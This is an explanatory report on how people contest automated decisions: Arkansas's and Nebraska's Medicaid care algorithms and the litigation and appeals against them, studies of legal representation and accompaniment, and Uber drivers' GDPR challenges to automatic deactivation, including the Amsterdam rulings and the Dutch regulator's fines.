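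The state cut care for nearly half of the people on the programme, according to Tech Policy Press' *Automation and the Fight for Care*. Participants who later sued in state court alleged an average cut of 43%, as Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) records. They described going without food, sitting in soiled clothes and missing treatments.

Arkansas officials said the algorithm was more objective than nurses, whose decisions had been open to favouritism, and that a substantial share of people had gained hours. Recipients replied that the state had produced no evidence of bias among the nurses and no data on how much people's hours had risen or fallen. Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who led interRAI, argued that a state with limited money should distribute it by a method that studies support. But he had advised Arkansas to exempt existing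 recipients or phase in the changes, and to let staff adjust some results. He said officials ignored him.

### What only the lawsuit uncovered

Dobbs could see that her hours had fallen while her condition had stayed the same, but neither she nor the woman who assessed her could see why. Kevin De Liban, an attorney at Legal Aid of Arkansas, recalled nurses telling people, "It's not me; it's the computer." At first, De Liban knew only that the state was using some new computer system. He started looking into it because Ledgerwood, who had already fought the department once over his hours, contacted him.

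The calculation came out only after Legal Aid sued in federal court in 2016 on behalf of Ledgerwood and Jacobs. It fills about 20 printed pages and is hard to follow without an expert. In court, De Liban asked Fries whether he could work out a person's category himself from their assessment, and Fries did so for Jacobs. After a break, the state's lawyer admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation, and the state restored Jacobs's hours.

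The company that supplied the software had installed a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes. Fries later reported to the state that this had reduced care for about 19% of beneficiaries. He thought a version that did account for diabetes suited Arkansas slightly better, but he did not call the company's choice an error, because the decision was close and New York uses the same version. The company had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, so the software miscalculated the care hours of hundreds of people and mostly gave them too few. The company's president accepted that this was its mistake.

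A recipient could not have discovered either problem from her own file. If she had obtained her assessment and seen that it recorded her diabetes, she could reasonably have concluded that everything was in order, because the error was in how the software used that answer. To find it, she would have needed the formula, the version the company had actually installed, and someone able to apply the formula by hand. De Liban told the court that getting that far had taken "hundreds of hours and thousands of dollars", and that nobody in the agency had caught the mistake until then.

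Individual appeals had not uncovered it either. At one point before the federal ruling, 196 people had appealed against their cuts and nine had won. Most of the nine were Legal Aid clients who won on procedural grounds, without proving that the calculation was wrong. De Liban thinks some of the people who lost may have had errors in their cases that they did not know about.

Officials nearly used the low number of appeals as a reason not to correct the cerebral palsy error. Lecher saw internal emails in which they suggested that people who had not appealed had given up their legal right to contest the cut. De Liban asked how anyone could have appealed against a software fault that the department itself had not found. In the end one official wrote that compensating people for the care they had missed "feels like the right thing to do".

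### The rulings and the next algorithm

The federal judge ruled that the state had not introduced the system properly, and Dobbs briefly got her hours back. The state then improved its notices, including a list of which answers had changed since the previous assessment, and went back to using the algorithm. It cut Dobbs's hours again, then quietly restored them while she was appealing, at about the time the cerebral palsy error came to light.

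A second lawsuit, in state court, challenged the rule itself. The plaintiffs argued that the department's public notice of the rule had never mentioned the new method. A judge temporarily barred the department from cutting their hours, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in November 2017. The court agreed that money could not make up for missed meals and care. It also held that the plaintiffs did not have to go through the department's own appeals before suing. Cigna has argued the opposite about insurance members who never appealed.

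In May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, banned the algorithm until the state had adopted it with proper notice. The department responded by issuing an emergency rule that kept the same method, and Griffen held the department in contempt of court. The Supreme Court later overturned the contempt finding by five votes to two, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, because his order had left room for such a rule. The department maintained that its agreement with the federal government required the algorithm. De Liban replied that the department could let nurses decide again.

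Arkansas stopped using the system after 2018 but did not return to nurses' judgement. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, by TechTonic Justice, an advocacy group that De Liban founded, describes what followed. The replacement was simpler but still used algorithms, and it found 30% of people on the programme ineligible for any care. Many of them lost their care before they had a chance to appeal. Legal Aid warned the state more than 20 times that this was illegal, then sued individual officials because states are generally immune from paying damages in such cases. The state settled for almost $500,000 and agreed to repair the appeals process, explain its cuts better and keep statistics. This account comes from the winning side, but the settlement had to address notice and the chance to appeal, the same issues raised in the first lawsuits.

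The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho had to sue to obtain the state's formula for care budgets, which the state called a trade secret. It brought the case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, in 2012, after some budgets had fallen by as much as 42%. The litigation revealed that the state had thrown out most of its data because they were so flawed, then built the formula on the rest. The officials who heard appeals would not question the formula's results because they considered that beyond their authority and expertise. The parties took five years to reach a settlement, and carrying it out has taken longer.

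### Nebraska's appeals

Many families in Nebraska have appealed, some with lawyers, but their results have been worse than in Arkansas, where few people appealed. In July 2025 Nebraska began using an interRAI assessment for people with developmental disabilities. The software places each person in a group with similar needs, and the group's index, where 1.0 is average need, determines the person's funding tier. The Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services' *Implementation and Use of Assessment Tools for Developmental Disability Waiver Participants Report* (2026) covers 4,570 people reassessed by May 2026, of whom 53% stayed in the same tier, 24% moved up and 17% moved down.

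Doug Straub, 45, cannot speak or walk and needs others to feed him and keep his airway clear. Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed* reports that the new assessment moved him from the high tier to the intermediate one, which halved the money for his day programme. His father, Lehn, had ten days to appeal if he wanted to keep the old funding in the meantime. Lehn hired an attorney and collected letters from Doug's doctors. The hearing took two two-hour sessions. When the attorney asked whether any of their corrections would return Doug to the high tier, the officials said no, and the appeal failed.

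Another father, Curt Safranek, listed 49 problems with his son's assessment. His son's index was 1.23, and the high tier begins at 1.24. The department changed several answers, but the index stayed the same, probably because a corrected answer has no effect unless it moves the person into a different group. The department refused his request for a second assessment by someone else.

Nicholas Bessey's annual budget fell by 35%, from about $194,000 to $126,000. The notice to his guardian gave no dollar amount and stated that his level "has not changed". At the hearing, she showed that his assessment was wrong about his health conditions, his medications, the unpaid help he received and his need for help with meals. In its order, quoted in Legal Aid of Nebraska's *First Amended Petition for Review of an Administrative Agency Decision* (2026), the department acknowledged these errors but ruled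 against him because he had not shown that correcting any of them would affect his funding.

Bessey's guardian had shown that some of the recorded answers were wrong. The department also required her to show that the corrected answers would lead to a different tier. She could do that only if she could calculate the tier herself, and Legal Aid alleges that the state's regulations do not disclose how the scoring works. The department could have entered the corrected answers and read off the result. Instead, it placed the burden of proof on the party that lacked the formula, much as the government, under Robodebt, demanded payslips from people when it had the power to obtain them itself.

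The table compares these appeals with those in Arkansas. The Arkansas contest rate is based on the assumptions that nearly half of the 8,800 participants lost hours and that the 196 appeals were the only ones.

| | Arkansas, before the federal ruling | Nebraska, to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People whose care or funding fell | About 4,000 | Almost 600 |
| Appeals filed | 196 | 238 |
| Appeals won | 9 | 0 |
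| Contest rate | About 5% | About 40% |
| Win rate | 5% | 0% |

Nebraska had closed 107 of its 238 appeals by then. It upheld its decision in 61, and the other 46 ended in withdrawal or dismissal. The department says some families withdrew after it adjusted the assessment, so a few may have got what they wanted. Some of the appeals may have concerned something other than a cut. Still, the contest rate was around 40%, far higher than among poorer homeowners in Cook County, and appealing made almost no difference because nobody had won at a hearing.

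The department says that its appeals office is independent of the disability division, although the division's director signed the order in Bessey's case. It also has an argument for the cuts. Under the old system, staff reassessed people mainly when their family or care team asked, so they recorded increased needs more often than reduced ones, and some people probably kept funding they no longer needed. That might explain some of the lost appeals, but not Bessey's, because the department did not find that his assessment was accurate.

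Bessey's lawyers have since taken the dispute to court. Four nonprofit organisations, including TechTonic Justice, support the case, according to Legal Aid of Nebraska's *Nebraskan with disabilities backed by four nonprofits sues state* (2026). The lawyers have asked the court to stop the state from using the assessment to set anyone's funding until it adopts and publishes proper standards, and to let people whose funding rose keep the increase. According to the petition, filing the case also suspends the cut to Bessey's budget under state law until the court decides.

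Families have had more success outside the hearings. In April 2026 Nebraska's legislature required supervisors to review every assessment that lowers someone's tier. Two parents who are mental health professionals presented seven errors in the system to a state advisory committee, according to News From The States. Few other parents would have had the expertise to do this. At the end of August the department announced in *DHHS to Pursue RFP Process for interRAI Evaluation* (2026) that it would seek an independent evaluation because of families' and advocates' concerns. By then, nearly 900 people had lost funding, and Ohio and Indiana were introducing the tool, according to KFF Health News' *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities* (2026).

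### Randomised trials of legal representation

Most of the nine winners in Arkansas were Legal Aid clients, but this does not prove that they won because they had lawyers. Legal aid offices have more applicants than they can take and tend to choose promising cases. Researchers can remove this selection effect by drawing lots to decide which eligible applicants are offered a lawyer, then comparing the outcomes of the two groups.

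James Greiner and Cassandra Pattanayak randomly assigned offers of representation among people in Massachusetts who were appealing over unemployment benefits and had asked a student-run legal clinic at Harvard for help. In *Randomized Evidence in Legal Assistance* (2012), they found no clear evidence that an offer raised a claimant's chance of winning, but they did find that it lengthened the wait for a decision.

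Some trials of eviction defence have found much larger effects. Tenants in New York City's housing court did far better when researchers offered them a lawyer. In a Massachusetts district court, Greiner, Pattanayak and a colleague found that tenants offered full representation also did far better than those offered only limited help with their paperwork. But a companion trial in a Massachusetts housing court found no clear difference between the two kinds of help.

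Part of the explanation is that these trials measure the effect of an offer, and some people who are refused find a lawyer elsewhere. Roughly,

- effect of the offer = (share with a lawyer among those offered one − share with a lawyer among the rest) × effect of having a lawyer

In a hypothetical trial with two groups of 100 people, a lawyer raises the chance of winning from 60% to 75%. If 90% of those offered a lawyer have one, and 45% of the other group find one anyway, the offer raises the win rate by 0.45 × 15, or about 7 percentage points. With groups this small, chance alone easily produces a 7-point difference, so the trial would probably show no clear effect even though lawyers helped. Many of the people the Harvard clinic turned away did find other representation.

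The people in the trials also differ. Someone who telephones a law clinic about an unemployment appeal has already recognised the problem, found a place to get help and asked for it. Greiner and Pattanayak suspected that many such callers could manage well enough alone. A trial of such callers doesn't measure how legal help affects claimants who never call, who may need a lawyer more.

How much a lawyer helps also depends on what the person deciding the case does. At an unemployment hearing, the examiner can question the claimant and the employer and draw out the relevant facts, which is much of what the claimant's lawyer would do. In an eviction court, the landlord often has a lawyer, the judge has little time, and the tenant may lose a good defence by not raising it. A lawyer adds most when nobody else will do that work, which could also explain why two courts in the same state produced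 different results.

If researchers offered lawyers by lottery to Nebraska's appellants, they would probably find no effect, because families with lawyers have lost too. The hearing officers accept corrections and then ask for a calculation that the lawyer can't make either. But the experiment would compare individuals under the same procedure, so it would miss the most valuable thing a lawyer did in Arkansas, which was to bring lawsuits that changed the procedure for everyone, including people who had never met a lawyer.

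### Caseworkers and accompaniment

Trials that offer people a lawyer start after those people have asked for help. In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) studied the earlier stage, when people decide whether to contest anything. In 2023 they interviewed 15 people in two cities near Boston about applying for public housing and rent vouchers: six applicants, two case managers, three lawyers and four housing authority staff. Near Chennai, in southern India, they held group interviews with 20 applicants from the Irula, an Indigenous community, who were seeking deeds to land to build homes on. They also spoke to local officials and to staff of a nonprofit that helps the Irula.

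Humans made all the decisions in both places. Karusala and colleagues chose the settings because governments are developing algorithms to allocate housing aid, so their findings concern the people who would face such systems, not the systems themselves. The study is small, and they recruited many of the applicants through the helpers whose work they describe, so people who received no help or gave up early are likely to be under-represented.

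One applicant near Boston, an immigrant from El Salvador, was denied priority housing and won on appeal with a case manager's help. When the researchers asked why she had been denied the first time, she said she still did not understand. A right to an explanation would have done little for her, because her case manager was the one who needed to understand the decision. She had not wanted to appeal because she felt grateful to be allowed to live in the United States and did not want to cause trouble, and she said she would not appeal again.

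Deadlines were a problem even for people willing to contest a decision. The housing authority generally gave applicants ten days to answer a letter and removed those who missed the deadline from the waiting list, where they might already have spent years. One woman checked on her application regularly for about a decade, until staff told her it was no longer there and she should reapply. The authority sent its letters by certified mail, which requires a signature, but one staff member doubted that people always received them. Another staff member tried to allow a couple of extra days for applicants whose address was a homeless shelter.

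Lawyers and case managers also helped clients explain their situations in terms that mattered to the housing authority. Tenants about to lose their housing aid would often apologise and promise that the problem would not happen again. A lawyer would instead explain that the client was being treated for anxiety and depression and would see a doctor about changing the medication. This addresses the authority's actual concern and may give the client a legal defence based on disability. An applicant who knows all the relevant facts can still lose because she does not know which ones matter. One case manager said that the authority also became more flexible about missed deadlines once a lawyer wrote to it.

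In the Indian villages, much of the work was keeping officials from losing applications. Coordinators told families to keep copies, and at each follow-up visit they asked the officer to sign and date the copy so he could not later deny receiving it. They went with applicants who were afraid to speak to officials alone. Several women whose husbands had disappeared could not get widows' benefits without a death certificate, and the district's chief official had repeatedly turned them down. They went to him as a group, the press took notice, and he issued the cards at once.

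Karusala and colleagues call this kind of help accompaniment, a term from Paul Farmer, a doctor who worked in Haiti and the United States. For Farmer it meant staying with patients throughout their illness, treating it, and helping with its causes and consequences, including financial ones. Accompaniment differs from ordinary advice because helpers learn from the people they help instead of assuming that they know best, act on their behalf in concrete ways, and continue until the person being helped considers the task finished. The Boston-area authorities sent a leaflet with a legal aid telephone number along with their refusals. The leaflet meets none of these conditions, and staff noted that it did not necessarily lead people to use the service.

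Karusala and colleagues also report limits to accompaniment. One woman had no legal defence against losing her housing voucher, and she accepted that an advocate could not have saved it. She still wished an advocate had been with her, so that she could have left the hearing with her dignity.

### Consumer assistance programmes

Patients with denied insurance claims can get more modest help from state consumer assistance programmes, which the Affordable Care Act funded. These programmes tell patients about their rights and help them resolve disputes with health plans. They recovered more than $18 million for patients in their first year of federal grants, according to the Commonwealth Fund. Connecticut's programme recovered $4.3 million in 2021.

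Federal funding has since ended. Programmes still exist in 31 states and the District of Columbia, and the Commonwealth Fund wants Congress to resume the grants so that other states can start their own.

The programmes can get money back for patients, but nobody has compared these patients with similar ones who had no help, so it is unclear how much they would have recovered by themselves. The sums are also small relative to the problem. Connecticut's $4.3 million is a little over a dollar per resident. Horný and colleagues found an average saving of $136 from successful challenges to denied claims. At that average, the state would have needed about 32,000 wins to reach its total, so it probably recovered much of the money in a smaller number of expensive cases. Patients with small bills would have little reason to seek this help.

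Many of the patients are also in health plans outside state jurisdiction, because most Americans work for large employers that pay their staff's medical claims themselves. A programme can explain to these patients how to appeal, but the state cannot order their plans to pay.

### Who gets the help

Legal help is scarce, which is the obvious objection to relying on it. A senior housing official near Boston said that most legal services for housing focus on people at risk of losing their homes, and that fewer help applicants whom the authority has refused. In 2016 Arkansas cut the care hours of about 4,000 people, and Legal Aid could not have represented each of them at a hearing. Even if Legal Aid had won every case, the algorithm would have produced the same cuts at the next yearly assessment.

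Scarce help also tends to reach people who already have some advantage. Ledgerwood held local office and had already been through a dispute with the department, and few of the others who lost hours could have been so well prepared to find a lawyer. One of the Boston-area applicants, whom the housing authority twice accused of not answering its letters, volunteered with a legal services organisation. She brought in the organisation's lawyers, as well as city councillors and television journalists, and she believed that officials would not have listened to her alone. If free help goes to those who look for it, the gap between them and everyone else may widen. Felstiner and colleagues suspected in 1980 that small claims courts had this effect.

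How a service finds its clients makes a large difference. The coordinators near Chennai went from door to door and recorded which families lacked which documents, so families did not need to know they had a problem. This was possible because the villages were small and had clear boundaries, and the coordinators came from the same communities. In the Boston area, case managers tried to reach people through schools and the housing court, and lawyers depended on referrals. Karusala and colleagues suggest that a system could ask applicants whether they want an advocate to contact them. That would cost little, but it would increase demand on services that are already understaffed.

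Lawsuits that challenge a whole system partly make up for the shortage of lawyers. One small legal aid office, starting with two plaintiffs, ended the use of an algorithm that set the care of thousands of people, most of whom had never appealed. In Australia, too, a few test cases brought by a legal aid service achieved what hundreds of individual tribunal wins had not. Such cases are a better use of a lawyer's limited time than individual hearings when the same error affects many people, particularly when the hearing officer has no power to examine the formula.

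Lawsuits are slow, and people need care in the meantime. Arkansas used its first algorithm for three years, and Dobbs twice lost hours of care and regained them while the case continued. Even after the plaintiffs won, the state chose the replacement system. De Liban could challenge that system too only because he and his clients were still there when the 30% lost their care, and because Legal Aid could pay for more litigation. A legal aid office becomes a repeat player when it can return to court against the same agency year after year, which requires money to keep lawyers who know the agency's systems.

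## Uber drivers contesting automatic deactivation

Uber drivers in Europe relied on a British union, two data-rights groups and a French human rights organisation, much as disabled people in Arkansas relied on one legal aid office that had the resources to keep going back to court. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers it had flagged for fraud and removed some of those with low passenger ratings. A driver who protested alone could spend months without learning what he was accused of. By August 2026 the organisations had won judgments in Amsterdam, and their complaints had led a regulator to fine Uber three times, for a total of €1.125 billion, none of which goes to the drivers.

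### What the software decided

The Dutch Data Protection Authority investigated Uber's deactivation system. According to a summary of its findings by the marketing news site PPC Land, software tracked how people drove and how passengers rated them. It closed a driver's account, cutting off their income from Uber, when their behaviour raised a suspicion of fraud or their rating fell too low. Drivers whose ratings stayed low could lose their accounts permanently.

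According to Sterling's August 2026 Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the suspicious behaviour included detours that raised the fare and trips that drivers accepted without meaning to complete. In location data, a detour around a closed road can look much like one taken to raise the fare, so a rule that catches fare padding will sometimes catch legitimate detours too.

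The amount of human involvement depended on the type of deactivation. The first three rows of the table follow the French data protection regulator's findings in *Automated decisions* (CNIL, 2026). The last row comes from a court case about individual drivers.

| Reason | Length | Who decided | Uber's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud | Temporary | Software alone | Suspensions were usually brief |
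| Low ratings | Temporary | Software alone | – |
| Low ratings | Permanent | Software alone, in some cases | It never automated permanent decisions |
| Suspected fraud | Permanent | Software, followed by a disputed human review | Two employees had to agree |

### What a deactivated driver could see and do

One driver with a rating of 4.94 could not log in, and customer support told him that Uber had deactivated his account for "fraudulent activities". He called and emailed for six months but never learned what the activities were, according to The Next Web's *Uber is being sued by drivers claiming to have been sacked* (2020). Four other drivers who later sued got similar messages. Only one of the four messages described the alleged behaviour, and Uber told all four drivers that its decision was final, according to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*.

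These drivers knew that Uber had deactivated them for alleged fraud, but they did not know which trips were in question, so they could not rebut the accusation with a receipt, a map or a passenger's message. In London, the accusation could also affect their work for other companies, because operators had to report dismissed drivers to Transport for London, which licenses drivers. A driver might therefore have to defend his licence without knowing the details of the accusation.

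The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) counted more than 1,000 drivers whom Uber dismissed without an appeal between 2018 and October 2020. Uber says that its policies include human reviews and opportunities to dispute a suspension. The Dutch regulator has not published the number of drivers affected, so nobody can calculate a contest rate or a win rate to compare with those in Cook County or health insurance.

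### Article 22 of the GDPR

*Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that lawyers sometimes call Article 22 the "Kafka provision". It applies when a decision about a person is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on that person. Losing an account that provides one's income easily counts as a similarly significant effect.

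Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, with three exceptions. A company may automate such a decision if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Article 15 also gives the person a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

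The GDPR's prohibition covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) points out that most automated systems supplement human judgement and so appear to escape it. European regulators say that routine approval doesn't count as human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. But a driver can't see whether the person who approved his deactivation actually reviewed the case.

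The EU's Court of Justice has since widened the use of Article 22 in two rulings. The first, in December 2023 (case C-634/21), concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had contributed to a refused loan. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant might get no explanation, because the lender does not know how the score works and the agency would have no duty to explain it. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that companies must obey whether or not anyone invokes it, so in theory a driver does not need to know the law to be protected.

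*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that, after the SCHUFA ruling, a company could satisfy the human oversight rules in the EU's AI Act and still be making an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

The February 2025 ruling in case C-203/22 concerned an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be. Nicholas Bessey's guardian lacked that information in Nebraska. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on each side.

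Both rulings came after the drivers' most important judgment, and the Amsterdam judges had to decide for themselves what counted as human involvement.

### The review team in Kraków

In October 2020 four drivers, three from Britain and one from Portugal, sued Uber in Amsterdam, where its European headquarters are. The ADCU and Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that helps platform workers obtain their data, supported them. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, Uber replied that its software only flagged possible problems. It said a specialist team then investigated under internal protocols, and two team members had to agree before Uber closed an account.

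In March 2021, the District Court accepted Uber's claim that people had made the decisions. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) explain in *The Ola & Uber judgments* that Dutch civil procedure treats a statement as proven if the other side does not contest it, and the drivers had not contested Uber's description of the team. They could hardly have known what happened in an office in Kraków. Because of this finding, the court also denied the drivers an explanation of the software, which might have helped them show that the decisions were automated.

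A few weeks earlier, the same court had ordered Uber to reinstate six other drivers and pay €150,000 in fines and compensation. It ruled by default because Uber had not appeared. Uber said it learned of the case only that April and blamed the union's lawyers for not following the proper procedure, according to ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021). The judgment reveals little about how Uber made its decisions, because no one tested the evidence.

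On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the March ruling for three of the four drivers. The judges found that Uber had failed to show that the Kraków team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act", as translated in WageIndicator's *April 2023*, though they did not find that the team had never looked at the files. Uber offered no examples or figures of cases in which staff had contacted a suspended driver and then used the conversation to decide whether to close the account. It also did not explain how its employees had influenced these three decisions. The fourth driver lost because nobody disputed that he had been given a personal interview before Uber deactivated him, which made real human involvement plausible enough.

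The main change on appeal was that the burden of proof moved from the drivers to Uber. The drivers had lost in the first court because they could not rebut Uber's description of a process they had never seen. Uber lost the appeal because, despite having all the records, it could not document that process.

The interview test is practical, but it covers only procedure. If an employee interviewed a driver, misjudged the evidence and closed the account, Article 22 would not help the driver. The court also did not decide whether any of the four had committed fraud, so a driver could win the case and still face the accusation.

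The court also rejected Uber's argument that its fraud checks were trade secrets. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the judgments, the judges considered a complete refusal to disclose the information neither necessary nor proportionate, since Uber could release part of it. Uber had to disclose which factors it had considered and their general weight, in enough detail for the drivers to understand the reasons.

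Two companion rulings on the same day concerned groups of drivers who had asked Uber and its competitor Ola for data about the software that assigned rides and calculated fares. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber, Ola found to violate drivers' rights* lists ride assignment, pricing, driver ratings and fraud probability scores among the decisions that met the legal test.

Metikoš criticizes the court for giving the right to an explanation only to people who face a fully automated decision. In 2020 the Austrian regulator had granted that right in a case where the decision was not fully automated. Under the Dutch court's reading, a company that adds a real human review no longer has to explain the software, even if the reviewer usually agrees with it.

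### Disobeying the order

Six months later the two sides were back in court because Uber had not supplied the explanation. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber sent two of the drivers more details about the human review, which the appeal judges had already discounted, but nothing about the profiling or the factors behind it. Uber argued again that the decisions had not been automated. Personnel Today reported that it also cited trade secrets and the "very specific circumstances" in which it had flagged the accounts.

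The District Court rejected these arguments on 5 October 2023. It ordered Uber to pay the two drivers €584,000, equal to 146 days at €4,000 a day, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. The judge refused to cap the amount and said that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to protect its business and revenue model.

This was the largest sum a court awarded to individual drivers in these cases, but it was a penalty for disobeying an order, not compensation for lost work. Two people received it because they had sued, won, and gone back to court to enforce the judgment, while everyone else benefited from the precedent.

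### The French complaint and three fines

The other route started in France, where 171 drivers took their grievances to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a human rights organisation. Brahim Ben Ali led the drivers' movement, and the Swiss association PersonalData.IO helped them retrieve their data. The LDH filed a collective complaint with the CNIL on the drivers' behalf in 2020 and added to it in 2021.

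Under the GDPR, a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the regulator in the country of its European headquarters. The CNIL therefore passed the complaint to the Dutch regulator, which began to investigate in April 2021, according to Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*. The drivers' file led to three decisions:

| Date of decision | Fine | Reason |
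|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | €10 million | Poor information for drivers about their data and obstacles to obtaining it |
| July 2024 | €290 million | Sending drivers' data to the United States without adequate safeguards |
| August 2026 | €824.99 million | Deactivating drivers automatically and not informing them properly |

The drivers waited six years for the decision about their accounts. Uber had ended the conduct in 2022, four years before the fine and while the investigation was under way. The investigation may have prompted the change, but the timing alone does not prove it. The change did not help drivers whom the software had removed in 2019.

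The maximum fine under the GDPR is 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. Uber's turnover was about €44.5 billion in 2025, so the maximum was €1.78 billion, and the regulator imposed a little under half of that. Uber called the fine disproportionate and has appealed. It said that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021, and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief.

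The fine works out to about €6.5 million for each of the 126 drivers, and the GDPR requires regulators to consider how many people a violation affected, so Uber's argument has some legal basis. But the count of 126 covers only one year out of five and excludes everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. Even a short suspension can cost a driver a week's rent. The regulator would strengthen its case by publishing its own count of affected drivers.

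The appeal could take years. Uber is also still fighting the 2023 and 2024 fines, and PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines was annulled or under challenge. In Galanter's terms, Uber is a repeat player with the resources to wait, though the LDH has become a repeat player too, because it can follow a single complaint through three decisions.

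### Claims for compensation

Fines go to the state, so people who want compensation have to claim it separately under the GDPR and prove their loss. PersonalData.IO's *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026) describes the outcome as the result of the association's work with the French drivers. Its founder, Paul-Olivier Dehaye, told Reuters that the association was preparing a class action for compensation. If the regulator's finding survives the appeal, the drivers will have much less to prove about Uber's conduct, but each driver would still have to prove how much work they lost because of the software.

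Another collective claim, about pay rather than deactivation, reached the Amsterdam District Court within weeks of the fine. Richardson (2026), in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*, reports that Worker Info Exchange (WIE) International filed it for drivers in the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Germany, Poland, Romania and the UK. OECD's *Uber Drivers Sue Over Harmful Algorithmic Pay System* (2026) puts their number at more than 240,000. In the official extract of the summons, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, WIE International argues that Uber breaks Article 22 when its software decides which driver gets a ride and how much the driver earns from it. WIE International also seeks damages for the data transfers to the United States that led to the 2024 fine.

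The foundation commissioned the consultancy Oxera to estimate the loss from records of actual rides that drivers had obtained through access requests. In the UK data, 66.7% of drivers earned less as a result of the automated system, losing an average of £5,337 a year. In the Dutch data, 48% earned less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. These averages cover only the drivers who lost income. The percentages could also be too high, because drivers who think their pay has fallen have more reason to request their data. Oxera calls the estimates preliminary.

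The claim covers people who completed at least one ride after 1 December 2020, unless the court picks another date. It therefore excludes drivers whom Uber had permanently removed before then, probably including the four who sued in October 2020.

### What one driver could not do alone

*How to retrieve your data?* (2025), a guide from PersonalData.IO for platform workers, estimates that a request through the Uber app takes five minutes and a formal GDPR request, which yields more data, takes another ten. A driver can find a wrong entry in his own record, but he would need many drivers' records to show that suspensions follow the same pattern every time, or that pay falls for some drivers and rises for others. Worker Info Exchange has tried to solve this with a data trust, which makes requests for many drivers and pools the results. Uber called this an abuse of GDPR rights, according to Social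 Europe's *UK gig drivers recognised as workers*.

The organisations also secured funding. The Digital Freedom Fund's *Secret algorithms and hidden data flows violating rights of "gig workers"* describes the Amsterdam litigation over data and transparency, in which a grant from the fund supported Worker Info Exchange. Without such help, a deactivated driver would have had to pay for a lawyer in another country just after losing his income. EU law allows nonprofits like the LDH to complain to a regulator on people's behalf, and Dutch law allows a foundation to sue for a whole group with similar interests. A regulator can demand a company's internal records, so the French drivers did not have to prove what happened in Kraków themselves.

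Being able to wait may have mattered most, since a union can keep a case going for years, while a driver with car payments has to find other work within weeks. None of these procedures could restore his account quickly. That would take a prompt individual appeal, which drivers in the United States are suing to get. In April 2026 Rideshare Drivers United, which represents about 20,000 app-based workers, sued Uber in San Francisco for allegedly ignoring a legal duty to provide an appeals process for deactivated drivers (Wallace, 2026, *Rideshare drivers sue Uber for deactivations without appeal*). American organisers also use software to estimate the wages a driver lost while locked out, and *FareShare* (2025) presents one such tool.

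Drivers who never hear of a collective action can miss out on compensation. In a survey that the Dutch regulator published in April 2026, almost 40% of people in the Netherlands were unaware that they can ask for a person to step in when software decides about them. A complaint to a regulator can help uninformed drivers anyway, because a change in the company's practice covers everyone. But in Dutch collective actions for compensation, people who live abroad normally have to opt in, and most of the drivers in the pay claim live outside the Netherlands. Some of them may therefore lose a payment they never knew about, like the Robodebt victims who did not register for the second settlement.

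Drivers also cannot use this route if a person really did review their case and got it wrong. Article 22 gives them no claim, and the collective actions against Uber concern decisions made without meaningful human involvement. These drivers have to argue over the evidence in their own case, alone or with a union representative.

### New rules in the UK and the EU

UK drivers who contest future deactivations will do so under different rules, because the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions that took effect in February 2026. A company may now base almost any significant decision solely on automated processing if it does not use sensitive data, such as health records. The company must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful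 human involvement, which is close to the test that the Amsterdam judges applied.

The safeguards resemble the old ones, but they now matter more. Under the old article, a company that let software dismiss a driver without a valid exception broke the law even if he never complained. The new provisions can make such a dismissal lawful, which leaves the driver to rely mostly on what he can do afterwards. In effect, only people with the time and confidence to object will get a human review. The ADCU warned in 2023 that an earlier version of the bill would gut drivers' protection.

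The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. It would turn Article 22 from a right into a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. A company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. Under that rule, Uber might have argued that it needed to suspend suspected fraudsters instantly to carry out its contracts with drivers, and PPC Land concludes that the analysis of its conduct would have been different. People would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision. The change was still a proposal in August 2026.

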